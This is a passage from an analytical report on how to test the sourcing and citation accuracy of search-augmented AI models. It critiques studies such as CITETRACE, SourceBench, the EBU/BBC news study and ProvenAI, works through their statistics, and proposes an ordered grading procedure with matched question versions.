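One objection to scoring by source type is that an expert's blog may be right. Suppose a kidney specialist explains the 20 mg limit for tolumerin on a personal blog and links to the 2025 guideline. CITETRACE would give the blog a 1, the same as a post by someone with no medical training. Similarly, a drug company's page on medicine scores 2, even though the manufacturer's leaflet is an obvious place to look up a drug's maximum dose.

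This objection shows that a low score should not be treated as a sign of error, but it is less convincing against using the score as a warning. Most readers cannot easily tell a specialist from someone who claims to be one, and the bixonimania preprints also named their authors and a university. A model that found the specialist's blog could follow the link and cite the guideline directly.

The other objection is that an official page may be wrong. The 2019 tolumerin guideline would score 5 for suitability if it were still on the publisher's website, and so would a current guideline with a misprinted dose. The outdated guideline fails on currency. But it is reasonable to rely on a current official guideline even when it contains an error the reader has no way to spot, so for the misprinted guideline R should be yes and T no. An evaluation that reported only source types would miss the misprint.

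Source type can still help a checker decide which claims to check first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model makes 1,000 claims, 700 from official pages and 300 from blogs, and that 3% of the first group and 20% of the second are false. That gives 21 false claims from official pages and 60 from blogs. A checker that flagged every claim from a blog would catch 60 of the 81 false claims, or 74%, but 240 of its 300 flags would be on true claims. The share of claims from unsuitable sources, 30%, would be a very poor estimate of the share that are false, 8.1%.

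CITETRACE cannot supply the real numbers because Seo and colleagues did not grade whether the answers were true. If they graded a sample, they could compare the share of true claims at each suitability score. A clear rise in that share from score 1 to score 5 would support the table, while a flat result would suggest that the table measures only reputation.

### Rating individual pages

A grader can reduce the problem with the expert's blog by looking at the page itself. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates each cited page from 1 to 5 on eight features. Three concern the content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, author accountability, clarity of ownership, the website's reputation and ease of reading. The kidney specialist's blog could score well on author accountability even if it had little reputation.

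Jin and colleagues tested 12 systems on 100 questions and rated 3,996 pages. GPT-5 came first overall and on six of the eight features, which fits its low rate of unsuitable sources in CITETRACE. SourceBench does not check whether the answer describes the page correctly, so GPT-5's fidelity failures would not have affected its rank. They also found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with a weaker one, which is further evidence that the search system matters a great deal.

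The factual accuracy feature partly brings back the circularity problem. A page gets the top score if its claims are verifiable and it cites evidence for them, which a grader can see without knowing the answer. But it gets the lowest score if it contains false claims, so the grader has to know what is true. A language model grader with outdated knowledge could give a low score to a page that is correct.

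Combining the features also hides which one failed. The overall score weights content and page attributes 3 to 2. If this ratio applies to the two groups as a whole, a page that scores 1 for factual accuracy and 5 for everything else would still average 4.2. Readability also counts, although a page cluttered with advertisements can still be trustworthy.

The automatic ratings are less precise than Jin and colleagues suggest. Two graduate students rated 45 pages by hand, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of the language model that graded the rest. They report that the model's ratings were within 0.5 points of the students' on every feature, but the average errors in their results were 0.54 for ownership, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness. They also chose the model's example ratings from the same 45 pages, so the errors on new pages may be larger. Another reason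 for an outside team to repeat the test is that one of the researchers is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

### Learning which sources to trust

CITETRACE and SourceBench rate sources after the model has answered. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability beforehand and use it to choose which documents the model relies on. They argue that a source's reputation may not reflect its reliability, so they look at how often it agrees with other sources.

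Their method first divides the documents by source, which can be a whole website or a single social media account. It then estimates reliability in four steps:

1. The system generates a set of factual questions and answers each one separately from each source. If a source has nothing relevant, its answer is "I don't know".
2. The sources vote on each question, all with the same weight at first, and the answer with the most support wins.
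3. Each source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. The system gives each source a new weight, v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. It then repeats the vote until the weights settle.

If three sources end up with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their weights are 1.7, 0.8 and −0.1. When the second and third agree on an answer and the first disagrees, the first source's answer wins by 1.7 to 0.7, although a simple majority vote would have chosen the other answer. To answer a user's question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source, stops when it has enough sources with relevant documents, and takes a weighted vote among them.

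Hwang and colleagues tested this on sources they built from a mix of true documents and generated misinformation, so they knew how reliable each was. In one version, every source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. They report that their method consistently beat systems that ignore reliability and also gave useful estimates of reliability for real sources.

The method avoids the circle because it judges a source by its answers to other questions. It could give the kidney specialist's blog a high weight if the blog usually agreed with good sources, and reduce the weight of an official site that was often wrong. But it measures agreement, and sources can agree because they copy each other. Suppose one source answers four questions correctly, while two others share the same wrong answers to two of them. The two win the first vote on both questions, so they each score 1.0 and the accurate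 source scores 0.5. The new weights are 2, 2 and 0.5, which makes the error harder to correct in the next round.

Bixonimania would be especially hard for this method. Sources with nothing on the disease would count as "I don't know" and drop out of the vote, leaving the blogs, the preprint server and the journal. All of these described the disease as real, and the journal article had taken the claim from a preprint. The server's good record on other subjects would give the false answer even more weight.

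## Why the failures become mixed, and how a test can keep them apart

Imagine two search-augmented systems that each answer 100 questions. Both give 80 sound answers, and each of the other 20 answers has exactly one fault:

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 15 | 1 |
| Outdated fact | 3 | 12 |
| Poor source | 2 | 7 |
| Sound answer | 80 | 80 |

A test that reported only the last row would give both systems a score of 80 and would not show that they need different repairs. A program that looked up every reference and made the model replace any it could not find would, if it worked perfectly, raise System A to 95 sound answers but System B only to 81. A search engine that always selected the latest edition would raise A only to 83 but B to 92.

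In real results, one answer can have several faults. It may cite an unsuitable page, misdescribe it and reach a false conclusion. A developer therefore needs to know how often the faults occur together, as well as how often each one occurs.

### Sourcing and accuracy in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, graded the sourcing and accuracy of news answers separately. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They also judged whether each answer distinguished opinion from fact and gave enough context.

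According to EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue of any kind. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% and major accuracy problems 20%. These add up to 51%, which is six points more than 45%, so at least 6% of the answers had both. The overlap could be as high as 20% if every answer with a major accuracy problem also had a serious sourcing problem. The totals therefore don't show whether fixing the sourcing would probably improve the accuracy.

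For Gemini, the figures are more informative. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, and The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports sourcing issues in 72%, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. Only about 4% of Gemini's answers therefore had a significant issue but no sourcing problem. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, Gemini alone accounted for nearly 60% of all the sourcing problems, and the other three averaged about 17%. (These calculations are not in the study.)

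Each of the two categories still combines different failures. Accuracy covers both hallucinated details and outdated information, such as an answer that named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. Sourcing covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. EBU's companion toolkit divides these further and includes claims about sources that a reader cannot verify. A missing attribution leaves nothing to check against the four questions, while an incorrect one may fail on whether the source exists or whether it supports the claim.

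The totals also depend on how serious a problem must be to count. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that the share of answers with a problem rises from 45% to 81% when less serious problems are included.

The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU also asked developers to publish their own results regularly, by language and market. Developers have since updated the assistants, so the October 2025 figures are more useful as an example of how to grade than as a measure of how well current products perform.

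### Whether CITETRACE's failures are independent

In CITETRACE, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on purpose. Seo and colleagues claim that the three kinds of failure are statistically independent, meaning that a failure of one kind makes the others neither more nor less likely. If so, the share of citations with all three should be

0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 = 0.42%

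They found 3,174 such citations among 761,495, which is also 0.42%.

This match is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because three kinds of failure are independent only if every pair is also independent, and the product of all three rates does not test the pairs. Seo and colleagues do not publish the pairwise overlaps, but we can calculate them using the reported shares of citations with only one failure: 22.2% failed only on fidelity, 19.8% only on suitability and 2.2% only on purpose.

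Let x be the share that failed on fidelity and suitability but not purpose, y the share that failed on fidelity and purpose but not suitability, and z the share that failed on suitability and purpose but not fidelity. Subtracting the single and triple failures from each total rate gives

x + y = 30.6 − 22.2 − 0.42 = 7.98

x + z = 27.1 − 19.8 − 0.42 = 6.88

y + z = 5.1 − 2.2 − 0.42 = 2.48

The solution is x = 6.19, y = 1.79 and z = 0.69. Adding the triple failures back to each gives the full overlap for each pair:

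| Pair of failures | Actual overlap | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity and suitability | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| Fidelity and purpose | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Suitability and purpose | 1.1% | 1.4% |

None of the pairs match. Rounding in the published figures could change each overlap by only about 0.1 points, and a gap of 1.7 points is very unlikely to arise by chance in a sample this large.

The product of the three failure rates matches the share of citations that failed in all three ways because two departures from independence nearly cancel out. Fidelity and suitability failures occur together about a fifth less often than they would if they were independent. But about 6.3% of the citations with both failures also had a purpose failure, compared with 5.1% of all citations.

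The match also depends on the cut-off. If a suitability score of 3 counts as a failure, 1.63% of citations fail in all three ways, compared with the 0.94% expected if the failures were independent. This is probably because company pages score 3 on many subjects and are often promotional, so the looser cut-off adds many pages that also fail the purpose criterion.

In one appendix, Seo and colleagues refer readers to a second appendix for a formal test of pairwise dependence. The second appendix repeats the triple product and the single-failure shares but does not contain the test.

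### What pooling unlike models does

Part of the gap comes from combining models with opposite weaknesses in one dataset. Suppose one model fails on fidelity in 10% of citations and on suitability in 40%, and another has the reverse rates. If the failures are independent within each model, 4% of each model's citations fail on both. When the two models' citations are combined in equal numbers, 25% fail on each score, so independence would predict that 6.25% fail on both. The actual figure is still 4%. Someone who saw only the combined data could wrongly conclude that one failure protects against the other.

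CITETRACE has this pattern, with GPT-5 stronger on suitability and the Claude models stronger on fidelity. Based on the published rates for each model, the overlap of fidelity and suitability would be an estimated 7.8% if the failures were independent within every model. Pooling therefore explains the fall from 8.3% to 7.8%, less than a third of the gap.

The rest must come from differences within models. One possibility is that a blog post is easy to repeat accurately because it often answers the user's question directly, while an official page may contain figures that the model has to combine. This cannot be tested with the published totals. Some of the pooling effect may also be an artefact, because Claude's measured rate of fidelity failures may be too low.

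Pooling may affect another finding. Seo and colleagues report that answers with more than 20 citations had a lower rate of fidelity failures than answers with one to five (28.2% versus 33.7%), but a higher rate of suitability failures (31.7% versus 22.4%). OpenAI's models averaged about six citations per answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost 13, so the two groups probably contain different mixtures of models, which could explain these differences. Comparing answers within each model would show whether the number of citations matters.

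The departure from independence is small, with a correlation of only about −0.08 between fidelity and suitability failures, so the scores measure largely different things. Seo and colleagues conclude that a test of any one kind of failure would miss most failures. That is true of fidelity if we count individual failures, because fidelity accounts for only 49% of them. It is not true if we count citations. About 53% of citations failed in at least one way, and a fidelity check alone would catch 57% of those. The two percentages differ because some citations have two or three failures.

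### How failures add up within an answer

Even a low failure rate per citation can affect most answers when each answer has many citations. If a share p of citations fail and the failures are independent, the chance that an answer with n citations has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on fidelity in 13.1% of citations and averaged 12.7 citations per answer. The formula therefore gives an expected 1 − 0.869^12.7, or about 83%, of answers with at least one fidelity failure. The actual share was 62.9%. The table compares the expected and actual shares for other models. The expected figures are not in the paper.

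| Model | Citations per answer | Answers with a fidelity failure: expected | Observed | Answers with a suitability failure: expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 83% | 62.9% | 99% | 70.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 50% | 35.6% | 85% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 96% | 80.9% | 38% | 21.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 9.0 | 99% | 91.8% | 92% | 54.2% |

The observed figures are all lower, which could mean that failures cluster, with several in some answers and none in others. Clustering is especially plausible for suitability, because the citations in an answer mostly concern the same subject. Any type of source is suitable for everyday topics, whereas a medical answer built on blogs will fail repeatedly.

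But the formula uses the average number of citations, and the actual number varies between answers. Suppose half of Claude Sonnet's answers had 2 citations and half had 23, an average of 12.5. If failures were independent and occurred at the same rate, 24% of the short answers and 96% of the long ones would have a fidelity failure, or about 60% overall. Varying counts alone could therefore explain the observed 62.9%. The public dataset has a row for every citation, so a researcher could separate the two explanations by applying the formula to each answer's own number of citations and averaging the results.

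The share of answers with a failure is also a poor way to compare models, because it penalises models that cite more. The two Claude models had similar failure rates per citation, but 89.5% of Claude Sonnet's answers had at least one failure, compared with 71.3% of Claude Haiku's. Sonnet could lower its share simply by deleting half of its references, including good ones.

Seo and colleagues state in their abstract that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation. That figure is the share of answers from Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, the worst model on this measure, that had at least one failure. The study did not follow any users.

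### Pages that the graders cannot open

A grader who cannot open a page usually cannot tell whether it supports the claim. Leaving out such pages changes the results if those pages differ from the rest. In CITETRACE, the software retrieved 231,105 of 396,670 web addresses, or 58.3%. It failed for 68% of addresses on forums and question-and-answer sites, 55% on blogs and social media, 33% on the sites of governments and other organisations, and 20% on news sites.

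These gaps bias the suitability rate in both directions, because many of the missing forums and blogs would have failed and many of the missing PDFs would have passed. About a quarter of the failed addresses led to PDFs or other office documents. Seo and colleagues estimate that including the missing pages would raise the rate for medicine, law and finance by 7 to 9 points.

The loss also differs between models, which can distort a ranking. PDF files made up 16.8% of GPT-5's citations but 3.3% of Claude Haiku's, so GPT-5 probably lost more of its good sources. Overall, the researchers could grade 81% of Claude Sonnet's citations but 41% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The two models had almost the same suitability failure rate among graded citations, 31.7% and 30.1%.

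One way to show how much the missing pages could matter is to assume first that all the ungraded citations were suitable, then that none were:

| Model | Citations graded | Failure rate among these | If all the others were suitable | If none of the others were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 31.7% | 26% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 30.1% | 12% | 71% |

The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the ranges are so wide that the data cannot show which model chose suitable sources more often. (The ranges and the shares of graded citations come from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.)

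An invented address can also look like a missing page. Seo and colleagues label between 2.1% and 15.5% of each model's citations "phantom" because nobody could reach the address. They describe these pages as never reachable in one passage and as once real in another. In their example, which was a real page, GPT-5 cited the US Fifth National Climate Assessment at a government address that went offline in June 2025. The label therefore seems to combine dead pages with invented ones. Phantom citations also don't affect the three failure rates, which cover only pages that the software could open, so a model could invent addresses without doing worse on any of them.

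### One judge for every score

Failures can also seem to occur together because a single judge makes the same mistake about several of them. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge could introduce systematic bias into CITETRACE, and encourage others to repeat the study with a different family of models.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of citations lack support and 20% come from unsuitable sources, and that the two failures are independent. They then occur together in 4% of citations. Now suppose that for one page in ten the software saves a cookie notice instead of the article, and the judge marks the citation as both unsupported and unsuitably sourced. Each measured rate rises to 28%, and the measured overlap rises to 13.6%. If the measured failures were independent, the overlap would be only 7.8%, so a researcher would find a strong link between the two failures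 that was caused entirely by the saved cookie notices.

A second judge who read the same cookie notice would probably make the same mistake. The testers should therefore check a sample against the original pages, ideally with different people for each score. Hiding the other verdicts from each grader also helps, since someone who has just rejected a source as a marketing blog may read its claims less charitably.

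Scoring rules can have the same effect even when the judge makes no mistakes. For example, HalluHard counts the content as failed whenever the reference fails, so the two scores move together by definition.

### One cause behind two failures

Some failures occur together because they have the same cause. A model that relies on a search extract without opening the page may repeat an outdated fact and cite a page that contradicts it, as happened in the study by Walters and colleagues. A test that checks both whether a claim is current and whether the cited page supports it will record two failures, although a single change in the model's behaviour might prevent both.

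Suppose a model opens the page for half of its questions. When it does, 5% of its answers are outdated and 5% have an unsupported citation. When it does not, both rates are 25%. Across all questions, each failure occurs in 15% of answers. Even if the failures are independent within each half, they occur together in 3.25% of all answers, compared with the 2.25% that independence would predict from the combined rates. A developer who looked only at the two rates might start separate projects to refresh the search index and improve the citations. If failing to open the page is the cause, making the model open it every time would reduce both rates to 5%.

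The overlap alone doesn't show that leaving the page unopened causes both failures. The model may open fewer pages when questions are hard, and that difficulty could cause both failures instead. To find out, a tester has to make the model open the page and see whether the failures disappear.

### A fixed order of checks

Much of this mixing is avoidable if testers decide beforehand what to check, in what order and on which answers. The following procedure uses the four questions from the start of the report:

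1. **Save the evidence.** When the system answers, store the date, the search results, the pages it opened and a copy of every cited page. This greatly reduces the number of pages that disappear before grading.
2. **Grade the conclusion.** Compare it with an answer key for that date, without showing the grader the references. A respectable source then cannot influence the verdict.
3. **Check existence.** Look up each reference, and record a wrong detail separately from an untraceable work.
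4. **Check support.** Compare the claim with the saved page.
5. **Check reliability.** Record currency and trustworthiness as two separate verdicts.

Each step needs an "unverifiable" label for cases the graders cannot decide. Graders should continue after a failure whenever the next check still applies. If they stopped at an invented reference, they would never notice that the answer was outdated as well. Once the developer had fixed the references, the next test would seem to show a rise in outdated answers.

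Here are made-up results for 100 answers with one reference each:

| Check | Cases | Pass | Fail | Unverifiable | Failures among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion is true | 100 answers | 82 | 15 | 3 | 15 of 97 (15%) |
| Reference exists | 100 references | 85 | 10 | 5 | 10 of 95 (11%) |
| Source supports the claim | 85 real sources | 56 | 14 | 15 | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Source is reliable | 85 real sources | 66 | 9 | 10 | 9 of 75 (12%) |

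More sources can be checked for reliability than for whether they support a claim, because a catalogue can show that a paper has been retracted even when its text is unavailable.

The percentage of supported claims depends on the denominator. The 56 supported claims are 80% of the cases that the grader could decide, 66% of the real sources and 56% of all the references. All three percentages are correct, and a company could advertise any of them as its "citation accuracy". Because the grader could not decide some cases, the number of real sources that fail to support the claim is also worth reporting as a range, from 14 to 29 of the 85 (16% to 34%).

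These totals still do not show which failures occurred together. Testers have to publish the verdicts for each answer so that readers can calculate every overlap directly. Readers cannot calculate the overlaps from the EBU's totals, and can do so for CITETRACE only by working backwards or using the full dataset.

### Three layers in ProvenAI

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) score an answer separately on whether it is correct, whether it cites the right documents and whether those documents influenced it. They used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which most questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, received ten retrieved documents and could cite up to two.

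The answers were correct in 53.5% of cases, and the average citation score was 71.6%. The citation score combines the share of cited titles that are correct with the share of correct titles that the model cited. Faizan and Alharthi conclude that the model often found the right evidence but still gave the wrong answer. The averages support part of this. Even if every correct answer had perfect citations, the wrong answers would still have an average citation score of about 39%. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Faizan and Alharthi state that some correct answers also had bad citations, but the averages do not show how often this happened.

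Both scores are fairly crude. The software compares the answer with the expected text, so a correct paraphrase can count as wrong. For citations, it compares only titles and does not check whether the passage supports the claim.

To measure influence, the system removes one document at a time and generates the answer again. The score for a document is

φ = 0.8a + 0.2c

where a is the share of distinct words that appear in only one of the two answers, and c is the same measure for their citations. Suppose the answer "20 mg" becomes "40 mg" without the 2025 guideline, and the citation changes as well. Of the three distinct words, only "mg" appears in both answers, so a is 2/3, c is 1 and the score is 0.73. Now suppose the model only changes its wording, from "20 mg" to "The limit is 20 mg a day", and keeps its citation. Then a is 5/7, c is 0 and the score is 0.57. The dose is the same, but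 the score is not much lower, so this measure mixes changes in substance with changes in wording.

Testing influence would have required 11 runs per question, or more than 81,000 in total, so the researchers switched off the influence check for the full test. In the one example they report, the model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the right two articles. When the researchers removed documents one by one, the system classified one cited article and seven uncited ones as influential. It labelled the other cited article a "hallucinated citation", its term for a cited document with little measured influence. This is a different use of "hallucination", because the article is real and relevant.

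The example is weak evidence that the article had little influence. The ten documents' scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest must have been at least 0.65. The cut-off is usually the median score for the question, so a document can fall below it even when removing it changes most of the answer. Removing almost any document apparently changed nearly all of the words, which may be due more to the instability of the small model's answers than to seven hidden sources. The researchers could check this by making a harmless change, such as reordering the documents, and seeing how much the answer changes.

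### Matched versions of a question

Removing a document is one case of a general method. The tester prepares several versions of each question that differ in only one factor, then compares the answers. Since the question itself stays the same, its difficulty cannot explain any difference in the answers.

For the tolumerin question, the basic version would supply the current guideline from its publisher. A second would add the 2019 guideline, to test whether the model recognises that this edition has been replaced. A third would add a blog by a company that sells the drug and that states the same correct limit of 20 mg, to test which source the model cites. A fourth would remove the guideline and leave only documents on other topics, to test whether the model invents a reference.

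Each version needs its own definition of a sound answer. Without the guideline, the best reply is to abstain. With the blog, the dose is correct whichever source the model uses, so grading only the dose would not show which source it used. The tester also has to keep the length and order of the documents as similar as possible across versions, and run each version several times because a model's answers can vary by chance.

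Suppose Systems A and B from the start of this section each receive 100 questions in all four versions. The table shows how many answers have the fault each version tests for, and how often the same situation arises in ordinary use. All the numbers are made up.

| Version | Share of ordinary questions | Fault | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current guideline only | 25% | any | 0 | 0 |
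| Replaced guideline added | 30% | outdated fact | 10 | 40 |
| Seller's blog added | 20% | poor source | 10 | 35 |
| Guideline removed | 25% | invented reference | 60 | 4 |

System A mostly fails when it has no suitable document, and System B when it has to choose between documents. Multiplying each result by how often the situation arises gives the original totals. For System A, 25% of 60 is 15 invented references, 30% of 10 is 3 outdated facts and 20% of 10 is 2 poor sources. For System B, the same calculation gives 1, 12 and 7.

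The two systems therefore both scored 80 partly because of the mix of questions. In another set, the current guideline might appear alone for 40% of the questions and alongside the guideline it replaced for another 40%, with the other two situations at 10% each. System A would then give 89 sound answers in 100 and System B still 80, although neither system had changed.

To create matched versions, testers must control what the search returns, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial products. Seo and colleagues propose giving different models the same documents, then giving one model different documents, to separate the effects of the search from those of the model. Developers can run this experiment on their own products, and outside testers can run it on any model that accepts documents in the prompt. The experiment would show how the model handles those documents, but testers would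 still need a separate sample of ordinary questions to measure how often each situation occurs.
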